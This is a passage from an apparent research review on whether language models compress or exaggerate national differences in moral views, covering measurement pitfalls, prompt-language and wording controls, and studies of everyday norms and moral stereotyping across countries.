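Results from a small number of countries are also uncertain. If 30 countries are a random sample of a larger group and r is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60, so a single question provides little evidence. Averaging over many questions reduces the uncertainty, but by less if the questions resemble each other. Eriksson and colleagues used 150 scenarios built from only 15 behaviours, so they checked their uncertainty by resampling behaviours rather than individual scenarios. Even when the mean B is 0.5, there may be strong exaggeration on a few topics.

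Pooling questions before calculating a correlation is a more serious mistake. Suppose people in every country rate bribery at about 2 and divorce at about 5. A model that answers 2 and 5 for every country will correlate highly with the survey across all combinations of country and question, because it reflects the fact that people disapprove of bribery more than divorce, even though it shows no differences between countries.

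Wang's pooled correlation over 1,260 combinations of country and question was 0.82, while the median correlation for single questions was 0.44. The questions also had scales of different lengths, which inflated the pooled figure further. The correlation was negative for 11 of the 42 questions, which the pooled figure did not show. Correlating each country's answers across all questions has the same weakness, and it gave values between 0.69 and 0.91 for every country in the study. Researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the correlation separately for each question, or by subtracting each question's average before pooling.

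### Controls for the country name and the language

A model that passes these tests may still have got its answers from something other than the country name. The simplest control is to give the wrong name. The researcher tells the model that a real German respondent lives in Portugal and changes nothing else. If the simulated answers match the German average as well as before, the name had no effect, and the information came from the other details in the description. If the match gets worse, the model's output depends on the name. In Wang's version of the test, a wrong name gave a worse match than no name. But like a match with the national average, this control can't show whether the model is using knowledge of the survey or the country's reputation.

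Removing the country's name is an imperfect control. Wang trained a program to guess the country from descriptions that didn't name it, and it was right 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for always guessing the same country. Details such as the type of schooling revealed the country.

If a researcher asks about Germans in German and about Turks in Turkish, any gap between the answers mixes the effect of the country label with that of the prompt language. Suppose a model puts Germans at 7.5 when asked in German and 6.5 when asked in Turkish, and puts Turks at 5 in German and 4 in Turkish. Changing the label moves the answer by 2.5 points, and changing the language moves it by 1. A researcher who used only each country's own language would find a gap of 3.5 points and couldn't tell that one of those points came from the language. Asking about every country in every language separates the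 two effects. Eriksson and colleagues did this for four countries, with mixed results.

Comparing countries that share a language is another way to tell exaggeration from accurate tracking. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire in the Global Study of Everyday Norms, so translation cannot explain the differences between their answers. A model that responds only to the language will give the same answers for both countries. None of the four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested reproduced the surveyed difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic, though this comparison covers only one pair of countries.

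A good test also includes countries that do not differ. If a survey finds the same average in two countries with contrasting reputations, any sizeable gap in the model is an exaggeration, and probably a stereotype. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes why similar checks matter in simulated experiments. In one set of 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant in people. A low W might contribute to results like this, because even a tiny gap between groups becomes significant when simulated people barely disagree.

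### Changing the wording and the answer scale

If a model really represents Germany and Iraq differently, the difference should survive a harmless change in how the question is asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and asked for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the spread between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

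This is strong evidence against comparing one model's answer in one format with a national average, but weaker evidence against a measured gap between two countries. If reversing the options moves the answers for Germany and Iraq by the same amount, the offset changes but the gap stays the same. Checking whether r and B change is a better test. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study with a more direct question, and again with a scale from 0 to 100. B stayed below 1 for all four models under all three prompts, so at least the direction of that result does not depend on the wording.

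Sometimes the answer scale does change the ranking. The European Social Survey asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, on a scale where low numbers mean agreement. When Wang gave the models only the range, 1 to 5, the correlation between the simulated and real country averages on this question was −0.82. The model probably reversed the scale rather than the moral differences between countries. With numbers alone, adding the country name made the ranking worse on most questions with reversed scales. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words, adding the name improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. A second model showed the same pattern.

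The response options can even create national differences. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues gave the model pairs drawn from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it again favoured some countries, but when a neutral option was added, it chose "no preference" every time. A forced choice can turn a weak leaning into an apparent hierarchy, but a neutral option can hide a weak leaning, so the result doesn't prove that the model has none. The experiment tested how the model values people from different countries, not how it predicts their opinions, but researchers asking for predictions must also decide whether to include a neutral option.

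The measured difference also depends on how the model chooses words. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, while sampling keeps some randomness. Libovický's Mistral model had a mean squared difference from the American data of 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. Between real populations, the figure was 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. The model was therefore fairly close to the Americans with sampling, but further from them with greedy decoding than Iranians are from Germans. Part of the reason may be that a single answer has to be a whole number, while a national average can fall between whole numbers. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples per question, whereas most of the earlier studies he lists used between 1 and 10.

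With so many defensible choices, a researcher could find a combination that supports almost any conclusion. Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the plan and the criteria before collecting data. Eriksson and colleagues did this for three of their four models, committing to claim compression only if the entire 95% interval for the average B was below 1.

### A competitor without a language model

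A model can get a respectable correlation just by reproducing similarities within regions, such as those among Scandinavian countries. To test whether the model adds more than this, Wang predicted each country's average from the survey averages of its regional neighbours, leaving out the country itself. These predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 with the real averages, compared with 0.44 for the main simulation, and came closer than the simulation to the true level on 41 of the 42 questions. Adding national income per person raised the correlation to 0.62.

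The language models in this comparison were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Comparing a model with the regional average also requires survey data from neighbouring countries, which researchers don't always have. When this data is available, a model that predicts no better than the regional average hasn't been shown to add useful information about the individual country. A stricter test would subtract the regional average from both the model's answers and the survey's, then correlate the remainders. This would show whether the model's answers distinguish Norway from Sweden, and not only from Egypt.

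A model that accurately tracks national views on divorce may not do so on bribery, so each topic needs its own test. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by six cultural dimensions and then by smaller sets of those dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, both in the human data and in the models' answers. Hullman and colleagues likewise argue that when researchers simulate experiments, agreement with people on the cases they have checked cannot rule out systematic bias on unchecked cases.

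| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Level offset | Answers that are too harsh or too lenient everywhere | Errors in the gaps between countries |
| Correlation of country averages (r) | Misplacement | Exaggeration and compression |
| Between-country spread ratio (B) | Exaggeration or compression in scale points | Misplacement |
| Slope (r × B) | Whether added spread agrees with the survey | Exaggeration when r is low |
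| Mean squared error | Overall distance from the survey | Whether gaps are too large or too small |
| Within-country spread ratio (W) | Too little or too much disagreement among compatriots | Whether the disagreement is random noise |
| Standardised gap and country share | Caricature | Equal shrinkage between and within countries |
| Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances | Wrong shape, spread or level | Which of these errors is responsible |
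| Self-correlation distance | Opinions that fit together too neatly or in the wrong way | Errors in the average answers |

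## Do models make countries' average moral views too far apart or too close together?

When researchers name a country and ask a model for that country's average answer, the model usually understates the gaps between countries. The best evidence for this concerns everyday manners. The evidence on contested issues such as divorce and homosexuality is weaker, because it comes mostly from small, old models or from comparisons that don't measure the size of the gaps. Models also overstate the gaps on some questions.

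### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate how appropriate people in a given society would, on average, rate a scenario such as arguing at a party. They covered 90 societies and 150 scenarios, repeated each request five times, and compared the results with the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They first explored the data with GPT-5, then preregistered their main predictions before testing the other three models.

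| Model | Between-country spread ratio, B (95% interval) | Correlation across societies, r | Spread across scenarios, model / survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 (0.38–0.49) | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) | 0.23 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 (0.41–0.55) | 0.33 | 1.51 |

All four models put societies less than half as far apart as the survey did, and correcting for noise barely changes this. The three preregistered tests succeeded, with each interval ending far below 1. The team had based its prediction on GPT-5 data that was missing most of its ratings because of a software fault. But the complete data showed stronger compression (0.49 instead of 0.58), and the preregistered tests did not use GPT-5.

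Within a single society, the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios were 1.33 to 1.58 times as spread out as the survey's (last column). A tendency to avoid the ends of any scale therefore doesn't explain why their ratings hardly differed from one society to another. The models also put the scenarios in roughly the right order within each society, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

The models were much worse at ordering the societies. The correlation was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of scenarios, depending on the model, so the differences were often between the wrong societies as well as too small.

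With this combination, a model that compresses differences overall can still exaggerate the contrast between two particular countries. In a scenario with B = 0.47 and r = 0.27, close to the averages in the table, the best linear prediction of a real gap from the model's gap is r / B, or about 0.57 times the model's gap. If the model puts two societies one point apart, they are on average only 0.57 points apart in the survey. The model misses most of the real differences and overstates many of those it produces.

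### Kissing, talking and reading the newspaper

The results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of behaviours was much the same for the other models.

Survey participants also said whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The models tracked societies better on scenarios that people called vulgar. The partial correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54 after controlling for how much societies differed on each scenario, and this was the second preregistered prediction to succeed. The other two objections had little relation to accuracy or predicted slightly worse accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that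 people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so models have more text to learn from. They call this provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

If they are right, models might also do better on sexual morality, which people often argue about in print, than on whether it is acceptable to read a newspaper in a restaurant. But a higher correlation would not by itself mean that the models had the size of the gaps between countries right.

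### Is the survey or the West responsible?

The survey's participants were volunteers. In the average society, 70% were students and the average age was 28. This could have changed the order of the societies and lowered the correlations. To test part of this, the team asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general. Across 54 societies, the correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the original prompt. The volunteers' answers on freedom of choice, gender equality and belief in God also correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative surveys. This is reassuring, but the comparison did not cover everyday norms. A student sample probably understates the gaps between societies, so the compression may be greater than it appears.

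The models' errors were smaller for more developed societies. After each society's level offset was subtracted, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index was −0.52 to −0.77. Two other facts explain most of this apparent Western bias. Developed societies have less unusual norms, and their ratings vary more from scenario to scenario, so models that spread their ratings widely fit them better. When the team took both facts into account, the standardised effect of development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15, and it remained statistically significant only for GPT-5 and Gemini. Development and the variation in ratings are so closely correlated (0.71) that these data can't fully separate their effects.

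The models compressed moral differences at least as much for Western societies as for Asian ones. They reproduced about 18% to 29% of a Western society's difference from the world average, compared with 26% to 44% for Asian societies.

A Western default did appear when the team left out the society's name. Three models then gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia. But these ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 surveyed societies, depending on the model.

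### Asking in the local language

The survey used local languages, but the main prompts were in English, so they might not have elicited everything the models had learned. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies using the survey's translations. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the shortfall in spread (the distance between B and 1) shrank by 22% to 69%.

The team also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages to see whether the wider spread matched the survey. The slope in the table below pools the scenarios, so those on which societies differ widely affect it more.

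| Model | B for 16 societies, English → local language | B for 4 societies, English → own language | Slope for 4 societies, English → own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.46 | 0.35 → 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 0.36 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 → 0.82 | 0.41 → 0.80 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.43 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.53 |

The clearest case is Claude, whose spread nearly doubled while its slope stayed the same, so the extra differences between countries were largely unrelated to the real ones. GPT-5.4's slope rose, but the increase was only as large as its standard error. None of the four changes in slope is clearly different from zero.

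For GPT-5.4, the extra spread seems to come from mixing languages. When the team asked about all four countries in a single language other than English, B was on average no higher than in English. It rose only when they asked about each country in its own language, as would happen if each language shifts the model's ratings up or down for every country alike. By contrast, more than half of Claude's increase appeared even when they asked about all four countries in the same language.

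For Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which shared an Arabic questionnaire, the slopes were close to zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, also found that one model's moral judgements varied with the language but did not preserve the differences between countries.

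### Divorce, homosexuality and other contested issues

Research on contested issues began with *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), which used the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls to test whether models trained on English text contain the moral norms of other countries. The models predicted these norms less accurately than models in earlier work had predicted English norms. Further training on the survey data improved predictions across countries but made the estimates of English norms less accurate.

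A group at Utrecht University then adapted the method in several papers. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) found that small models' scores mostly correlated weakly or negatively with the surveys. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) introduced a comparison of variances, and Mohammadi and colleagues used the same design in 2025.

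In the 2025 study, the researchers took pairs of sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" instead of "always". They calculated the log probability of the model producing each sentence and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over five pairs of moral terms and two phrasings to get a score for each country and topic. The World Values Survey covered 19 topics in 55 countries, and the Pew survey covered 8 topics in 39 countries.

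With both surveys converted to a scale from −1 to 1, the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and 0.138 in the Pew data. The five models' variances ranged from 0.004 to 0.021 for the World Values Survey and from 0.006 to 0.032 for Pew. Taken at face value, these figures give a B of 0.23 to 0.53 for the World Values Survey and 0.21 to 0.48 for Pew, close to the ratios for everyday norms.

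The resemblance means little, because differences in log-probability and survey responses are measured in different units. Doubling every score would quadruple the variance without any change to the model. The comparison shows that the models' scores varied little in the units the researchers chose, but it doesn't show that the models shrink moral differences.

Comparing topics within one model is safer, because it doesn't depend on the units. Countries differ most on sex before marriage and homosexuality, where the survey variances correspond to a spread between countries of about 2.1 points on the original ten-point scale. For stealing, the spread is only about 0.6 points. The models put the differences on the wrong topics. Across the 19 topics, the correlation between the survey's variances and the models' was between −0.20 and −0.04, and two models placed homosexuality among the topics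 on which countries agreed most. But the largest model had 774 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models, including GPT-4o, which rated each behaviour directly from −1 to 1. Its ratings correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew, while the correlations for Llama 2 70B were −0.33 and −0.60. The better models had clearly learned something about moral opinion, but the correlations appear to pool all topics and countries, so they are weak evidence that the models can tell countries apart.

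The errors in this study are ambiguous too. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.84 for stealing and 0.39 for divorce, on a scale spanning two points. Since countries differ little on stealing, a large error there means that a model either rates stealing as too acceptable everywhere or produces differences between countries that don't exist. The first explanation seems more likely, at least for the small models. In the variance study, their average scores on the World Values Survey topics ranged from 0.10 to 0.47, while the survey average was −0.58.

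### Moral foundations in 19 countries

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. He assigned the models personas that specified little more than a country, and collected 50 sets of answers for each of 19 countries. He concluded that the models homogenise moral diversity.

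The evidence that the models compress variance is weaker than the conclusion suggests. It is a graph of country averages for two of the smaller models, with no spread ratio. Even on that graph, Mistral 7B's averages differ more between countries than Llama 3.1 8B's, with a large offset from the human answers.

Münker also ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether answers differ more between countries than between repeated runs for one country. For three of the six models, the country label made a significant difference on nearly all of the 36 items (34 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 32 for Mistral 123B). For Mistral 7B, it made a significant difference on only two.

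Significance doesn't measure the size of the differences either, since even a tiny gap is significant when repeated runs are almost identical. The test also uses no human data, so it can't show whether the models' differences are smaller or larger than real ones.

Münker measured the average distance between the models' answers and people's, which was smallest for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.82) and largest for Mistral 7B (3.49). The unit is unclear, because one distance is 4.79 and two averages on a five-point scale can't be more than 4 points apart. Averaged over the six models, the distance was smallest for South Africa, among the largest for Ireland and by far the largest for Japan, which doesn't support a simple division between the West and the rest. The study shows that some models barely respond to a country label and others respond consistently, but it leaves open whether the second group exaggerates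 the differences between countries.

### Where the gaps are too large

Models do sometimes exaggerate the differences between societies. In the study of everyday norms, B was below 1 for 83% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the model. In the other 7% to 17%, the models put societies at least as far apart as the survey did, though some of these cases may be due to noise in the models' answers.

The choice of societies matters too. On a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios, the average B was 0.53 to 0.68, so differences between societies were still compressed, but noticeably less. Local languages add further spread, so a study with a different selection of countries and topics could plausibly find no compression.

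Models can also exaggerate differences between groups rather than flatten them. When D'Ecclesiis and colleagues simulated individuals, some gaps between age groups and between education groups were too large, perhaps because the models had strong associations to draw on. A country's reputation for strictness about sex could have the same effect. A model might then exaggerate the gap between Sweden and Egypt on homosexuality while compressing the one on talking in a library.

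*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which uses the World Values Survey, judges models more favorably on national differences than the studies of everyday norms do. Both results could be right. Broad values may be easier for models to get right than manners, and a model can correctly identify which countries are more traditional even if it puts them too close together.

### Topic, model generation or answer format

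Models have also understated national differences in life satisfaction. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were with their lives. After adjustment for income, health and other personal facts, national differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to 1.0 points in the survey, but mostly from −0.5 to 0.5 in the predictions. The models gave Mexico, Colombia and Peru effects near or below zero, although people there are more satisfied than their circumstances suggest. The models were given each person's country, and an ideal predictor would have used it to get the national averages right. The narrower range therefore can't be explained by the fact that good predictions of individuals vary less than real answers.

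Broad values show a similar pattern. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on a map that arranges countries by their survey responses. It found that telling a model to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers only part of the way to that country's position.

Topic clearly affects how well models order countries, as the results for kissing and newspapers show. It is harder to tell whether topic also affects the size of the gaps between countries. Eriksson and colleagues measured the gaps in frontier models' answers only for everyday behaviour. The Utrecht group studied contested issues but gave no usable spread ratio for GPT-4o or any other capable model.

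Newer models do not clearly show less compression. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower B than the older GPT-5, though the comparison is not quite fair because only GPT-5 reasoned before answering. The models tested are also no longer the newest, since the team used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 to help prepare the paper. Among much older models, the Utrecht correlations improved greatly for some and got worse for others of similar size.

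The answer format has a limited effect on B. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, without mentioning survey respondents, raised B by 0.05 to 0.13, to at most 0.55. Switching to a scale from 0 to 100 hardly changed it. Reasoning made little difference either. Gemini and GPT-5, which reasoned before answering, had a B of 0.47 and 0.49, and Claude, which did not, had 0.47. Reasoning may help in other ways, since Libovický found that models resembled survey respondents more when they wrote out their reasoning than when they gave short answers.

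Larger changes to the task could matter more. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared prompts that mention the user's country, prompts that ask the model to play a person from that country, and prompts that ask it to predict how people there would answer. It used 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the type of prompt strongly affected how closely the models' answers matched people's. Naming a country often changed the answers substantially, but did not always bring them closer to the survey results. Two studies using the same model and question could therefore disagree if one asks the model to play an Egyptian and the other asks it to estimate Egypt's average. Asking frontier models for national averages on both divorce and everyday manners, with the same wording and scale, would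 show how much of the disagreement between studies comes from the difference in topic.

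## Do models stereotype the moral values of non-Western countries?

Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari argue in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) that models do stereotype the moral values of non-Western countries. The models they tested overestimated how much people in some Western countries care about morality and underestimated it for several non-Western countries. "Stereotyping" here means an error that runs in a consistent direction for a group of countries. Such errors need not exaggerate the differences between countries, and on most kinds of moral concern they probably make countries look more alike.

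### What the team asked the models

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who completed the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire by rating each statement from 1 to 5. That is about 1,900 people per country on average, so sampling error should be small unless some countries contributed very few. The team weighted the answers by age and sex to match each country's population. For example, if young men were 40% of a sample but 20% of the population, each of their answers would count half as much. This weighting does not correct for differences in education, religion or willingness to fill in a questionnaire about morality.

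The team then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and other OpenAI models how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers, the equivalent of six models each rating 36 statements for 48 countries. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. All the models Dolan names are now several generations old.

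Because the models estimated only national averages, the study can't test for caricature.

To measure the overall error for a country, the team used the Euclidean distance between the model's six scores and the survey's. If e₁ to e₆ are the errors on the six foundations, then

distance = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + e₄² + e₅² + e₆²)

A model that is 0.3 points too high on every foundation has a distance of 0.73, and so does one that is 0.3 points too low. Distances like these can be used to find the countries a model gets most wrong, but not to calculate the between-country spread ratio (B).

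### Too high for the West, too low elsewhere

The preprint of the study names the United States, Canada and Australia among the countries whose overall moral concern the models may overestimate, and Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia among those they underestimate. Care was the foundation that the models overestimated most clearly, and purity the one they underestimated most clearly. Dolan adds some detail by region:

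- The models tended to put care and authority too high in Western countries.
- They put equality and purity too low in most countries, especially less Westernised ones.
- The total distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, also single out the Middle East and report that the models were more accurate about Western societies. The models could still overestimate Western concern, as long as their errors about Western societies are smaller.

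Two further tests gave similar results. In the first, the team surveyed 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. They then asked the models the same questions in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, so asking in English does not fully explain the original result.

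The second test used a different questionnaire, based on Morality-as-Cooperation. This theory explains morality as seven strategies for cooperating, including loyalty to family, returning favours and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the models again made large errors about non-Western populations. The choice of six foundations is therefore unlikely to be the cause, though a problem with rating scales in general could have affected both tests.

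The regional ranking is less certain. Münker tested models with the same questionnaire, and on average they matched South Africa best and Japan worst. Qwen 2.5 72B also came close to the Nigerian answers. He had the models answer as a person from the country, whereas Zewail and her co-authors asked them to estimate the average person's answers, and his distances also have problems. Still, his results are a reason not to assume that every model does worst on Africa and the Middle East.

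### The United States and India

These errors exaggerate the difference between two countries when the model overestimates the one that scores higher in the survey and underestimates the other. When it overestimates the lower-scoring country and underestimates the higher-scoring one, the errors shrink the difference or, if they are large enough, reverse it.

The supplement to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, gives average human ratings from the development of the questionnaire. In one round, 491 Americans and 380 Indians rated 90 candidate statements. These people are not the 48-country sample, the team had not yet chosen the final 36 statements, and neither group necessarily represents its country. But their answers show the direction of the differences between the two groups. The first two columns of figures below give the average ratings for the statements listed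 under each foundation. The last two show the scores a model would produce if it put every American score 0.3 points too high and every Indian score 0.3 points too low. These errors are invented, but they are in the direction that Zewail and her co-authors report.

| Foundation | United States | India | Real gap (India minus US) | Gap with invented errors | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.06 | 3.93 | −0.13 | −0.73 | Widened |
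| Equality | 3.17 | 3.62 | 0.45 | −0.15 | Reversed |
| Proportionality | 3.43 | 3.75 | 0.32 | −0.28 | Reversed |
| Loyalty | 2.73 | 3.87 | 1.14 | 0.54 | Narrowed |
| Authority | 3.07 | 3.81 | 0.74 | 0.14 | Narrowed |
| Purity | 2.45 | 3.46 | 1.01 | 0.41 | Narrowed |

With only two countries, B is the size of the model's gap divided by the size of the real one. B would be 0.4 for purity and nearly 6 for care. Averaged over the six foundations, India is 0.59 points above the United States in the human data. The invented errors would make the two countries almost equal. A model can therefore portray Indians as less morally concerned than they are without portraying them as less concerned than Americans.

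Real errors will differ from one foundation to the next. For each foundation, the model's gap equals the real gap plus the error for India minus the error for the United States. The models underestimated purity in most countries. If a model's purity scores were 0.2 points too low for Americans and 0.7 too low for Indians, the gap would fall from 1.01 to 0.51. To reverse the gap, the model's underestimate for India would have to exceed its underestimate for the United States by more than 1.01 points. That is a very large difference on a five-point scale, so the model is more likely to shrink the purity gap than to reverse it. On care, the two countries are nearly level, so even a small overestimate for Americans alone would produce a difference several times larger than the real one.

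If "stereotype" refers to a country's reputation, the errors that Zewail and her co-authors report are the opposite of what one would expect. A model that followed the familiar picture of a traditional, religious India and a permissive West would overestimate how much Indians value purity, and so exaggerate the gap. The reported errors are closer to what psychologists call valence inaccuracy, which Dolan describes as overestimating good traits in groups like one's own and underestimating them in others. They also differ from the exaggerated contrasts that Graham found in his earlier study of American liberals and conservatives.

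Non-Western countries also differ from each other. The same round of testing included 100 Iranians, who averaged 3.11 on authority, almost the same as the Americans and well below the Indians. They were much keener than the Americans to see rebels face the consequences of their actions (3.91 against 2.55), but put less value on teaching children to respect authority (2.13 against 3.13). A hundred people cannot represent Iran, and they may have been unusually secular or educated. But a model that gave Iran and India the same "traditional" profile would have been wrong about this group.

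### The same pattern from a model with no view of the West

Compression alone could produce the errors that Zewail and her co-authors found. In the data above, Americans average 3.15 and Indians 3.74, so a model that gave every country the same overall score of 3.4 would overestimate Americans by 0.25 points and underestimate Indians by 0.34. If other non-Western countries also score above Western ones, the model would overestimate Western countries and underestimate the others without distinguishing between them. Its total distance would be largest for the countries with the most unusual scores, which might well be in the Middle East and Africa.

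For each extra point a country scores in the survey, a model's error changes by the slope introduced earlier (r × B) minus 1. If the slope is 0.3, a country that scores one point higher will have an error 0.7 points lower. Any model with a slope below 1 tends to underestimate high-scoring countries relative to low-scoring ones, wherever they are.

Researchers could test for a bias specifically against non-Western countries by comparing countries with equal survey scores. If Poland and Indonesia had the same purity score and the model put only Indonesia too low, compression would not explain the error. Researchers could extend this comparison to all 48 countries by regressing the errors on both the survey score and a measure of Westernness. When Eriksson and colleagues made a related adjustment in their study of everyday norms, most of the apparent Western bias disappeared. Their study covered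 newer models and a different part of morality, so the result may not carry over, but it is a good reason to run the same check here.

### Do people in some countries just agree more?

The survey may also overstate how much moral concern differs between countries. People rate how well each statement describes them, so someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will score high on everything. The early rounds included some reversed statements, where agreeing meant less moral concern, and the answers to these are worrying.

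Indians agreed more than Americans that the human body is like a temple with something sacred inside it (3.76 against 2.96), but they also agreed more that there is nothing sacred about the human body (2.75 against 1.81). If the two statements are exact opposites, a real difference in attitudes should push the gaps in opposite directions, while a habit of agreeing with statements should push them the same way. The average of the two gaps (0.80 and 0.94) is then the effect of the habit, 0.87. Half the difference between them is the real difference in attitudes, which at −0.07 leaves the two countries practically level on this pair of statements.

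The two statements are not perfect opposites, and people easily misread negative wording, so 0.87 is a rough figure. But other pairs suggest the same habit. Indians were more likely to say everyone should love their own country, and also more likely to wish the world had no nations or borders, although someone could sincerely believe both. The habit is unlikely to explain every difference. Indians rated chastity as a virtue at 3.71 and Americans at 2.30, so subtracting 0.87 from the Indian figure would still leave a gap of about half a point.

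Atari and colleagues' tables for the next round contain none of these reversed statements. On the remaining statements, a habit of agreeing raises the scores for all six foundations. The same habit could raise scores on the Morality-as-Cooperation questionnaire, so the agreement between the two tests is less reassuring than it looks.

This matters more for interpreting the error than for establishing it. The team asked the models to predict questionnaire answers, and an ideal forecaster would have allowed for how people tend to answer. If the models predicted 3.0 for a country that scored 3.7, they were wrong about the answers. But UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* quotes Zewail as saying that the models portray less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) nations "as less morally concerned than they actually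 are". That claim is about the people, so it needs evidence that higher scores mean greater concern.

Online sampling is a weaker objection. Dolan notes that the respondents may have been more educated and globally connected than their compatriots. If so, they probably care less about chastity and tradition than the average Nigerian or Moroccan. The true national averages for purity would then be higher than the survey's, and the models would be underestimating them by more than it seems. The effect on equality and care is harder to guess.

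### Training text and human feedback

Atari attributes the errors to cultural biases in the training data and to the way companies adapt models for use as chatbots. Dolan explains that when the training data contains little text from a country, a model fills the gap with patterns from the more plentiful, mostly Western text. Adapting a model for use as a chatbot involves human reviewers who rate its answers during training, and these reviewers are often Westerners who apply their own norms.

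Gap-filling fits the errors about Nigeria and Morocco better than those about the United States. The models overestimate Americans' moral concern even though they have abundant American text to learn from. People may express more moral concern in writing than they report in a questionnaire, which would inflate the models' estimates. Human feedback might also inflate them, particularly for care, because reviewers who reward kind answers might teach a model to expect kindness from everyone. The study did not directly test either explanation.

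The team also looked for national characteristics that correlate with accuracy. Atari suggests that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could help by producing more honest text about how people live. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer, more secular and better represented online, and 48 countries are too few to separate these influences confidently. If countries with a free press also have less unusual moral scores, compression would produce the same association.

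*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, using the same moral questionnaire and the World Values Survey. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona reduced this only slightly. If feedback from American reviewers were the main cause, models built in China should answer noticeably less like Americans, unless their developers trained them on the output of American models or gave their own reviewers similar guidelines. A more direct test would compare one model's estimates for the 48 countries before and after training on human feedback. If feedback raises its estimates of how much Westerners value care, they should be lower before that training.

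## Does changing the prompt language bring out exaggerated national moralities?

A model's moral answers change with the prompt language, but the changes rarely look like exaggerated versions of national opinion. One model's answers varied too little between languages on sexuality and bioethics, where countries differ a great deal, and too much on political violence, which people in almost every country reject. Most studies of prompt language don't compare the size of these differences with the differences between people, so they can't show whether models exaggerate.

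### One language, many countries

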